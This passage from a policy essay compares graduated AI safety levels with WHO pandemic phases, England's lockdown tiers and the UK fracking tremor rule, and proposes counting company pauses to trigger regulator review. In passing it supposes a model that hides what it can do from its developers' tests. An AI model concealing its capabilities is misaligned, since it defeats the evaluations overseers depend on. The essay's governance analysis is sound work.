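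AI governance could easily repeat WHO's mistake, because computing power, like the number of countries with outbreaks, is simple to count but a poor guide to harm. WHO's remedy of leaving the response to health ministries is less suitable for AI. It was safe for WHO because ministries have their own reasons to protect their populations, whatever phase WHO announces. An AI developer would suffer only a small part of the harm its model might do, so if reaching a level did not oblige it to do anything, the public would have to rely on the developer's goodwill.

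England's experience is more worrying because its government had two advantages that AI developers may lack. It could add a fourth tier within days because it had already written and tried most of the rules in two earlier lockdowns. An AI company whose model exceeds its highest safety level would probably have no stronger safeguards ready. English officials also had daily figures showing that the tiers were failing. A series of small failures may give developers a similar warning about cyberattacks, but perhaps not about a model that hides what it can do.

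The fracking rule has the most in common with graduated AI safety levels, including in how the industry cites each pause as proof that the system works. It was stricter in some ways, because it had a numerical trigger and the British Geological Survey ran its own monitoring, so Cuadrilla could not have missed or hidden a large tremor. AI developers mostly run their own tests. Even with an outside regulator and a precise limit, pausing and restarting became routine and ended only after an earthquake that people could feel.

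A ladder could guard against this by counting how often a company pauses. For example, a company might be allowed to end its first two pauses in any twelve months by itself, but need a regulator's permission to end a third. OpenAI interrupted work on its most advanced models three times between August and October 2026, so under this rule a regulator would have had to agree before training resumed on 1 October. The regulator might well have agreed, but it would first have had to consider the three interruptions together.

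As with the earthquake, harm from AI can occur after a pause has begun. Stopping a training run does not recover weights that a thief has already copied, or undo what a model did while it had internet access. A pause prevents harm only if it begins before the danger can continue without the developer. To prevent harm from stolen weights, developers would have to improve security well before reaching the level that requires it.
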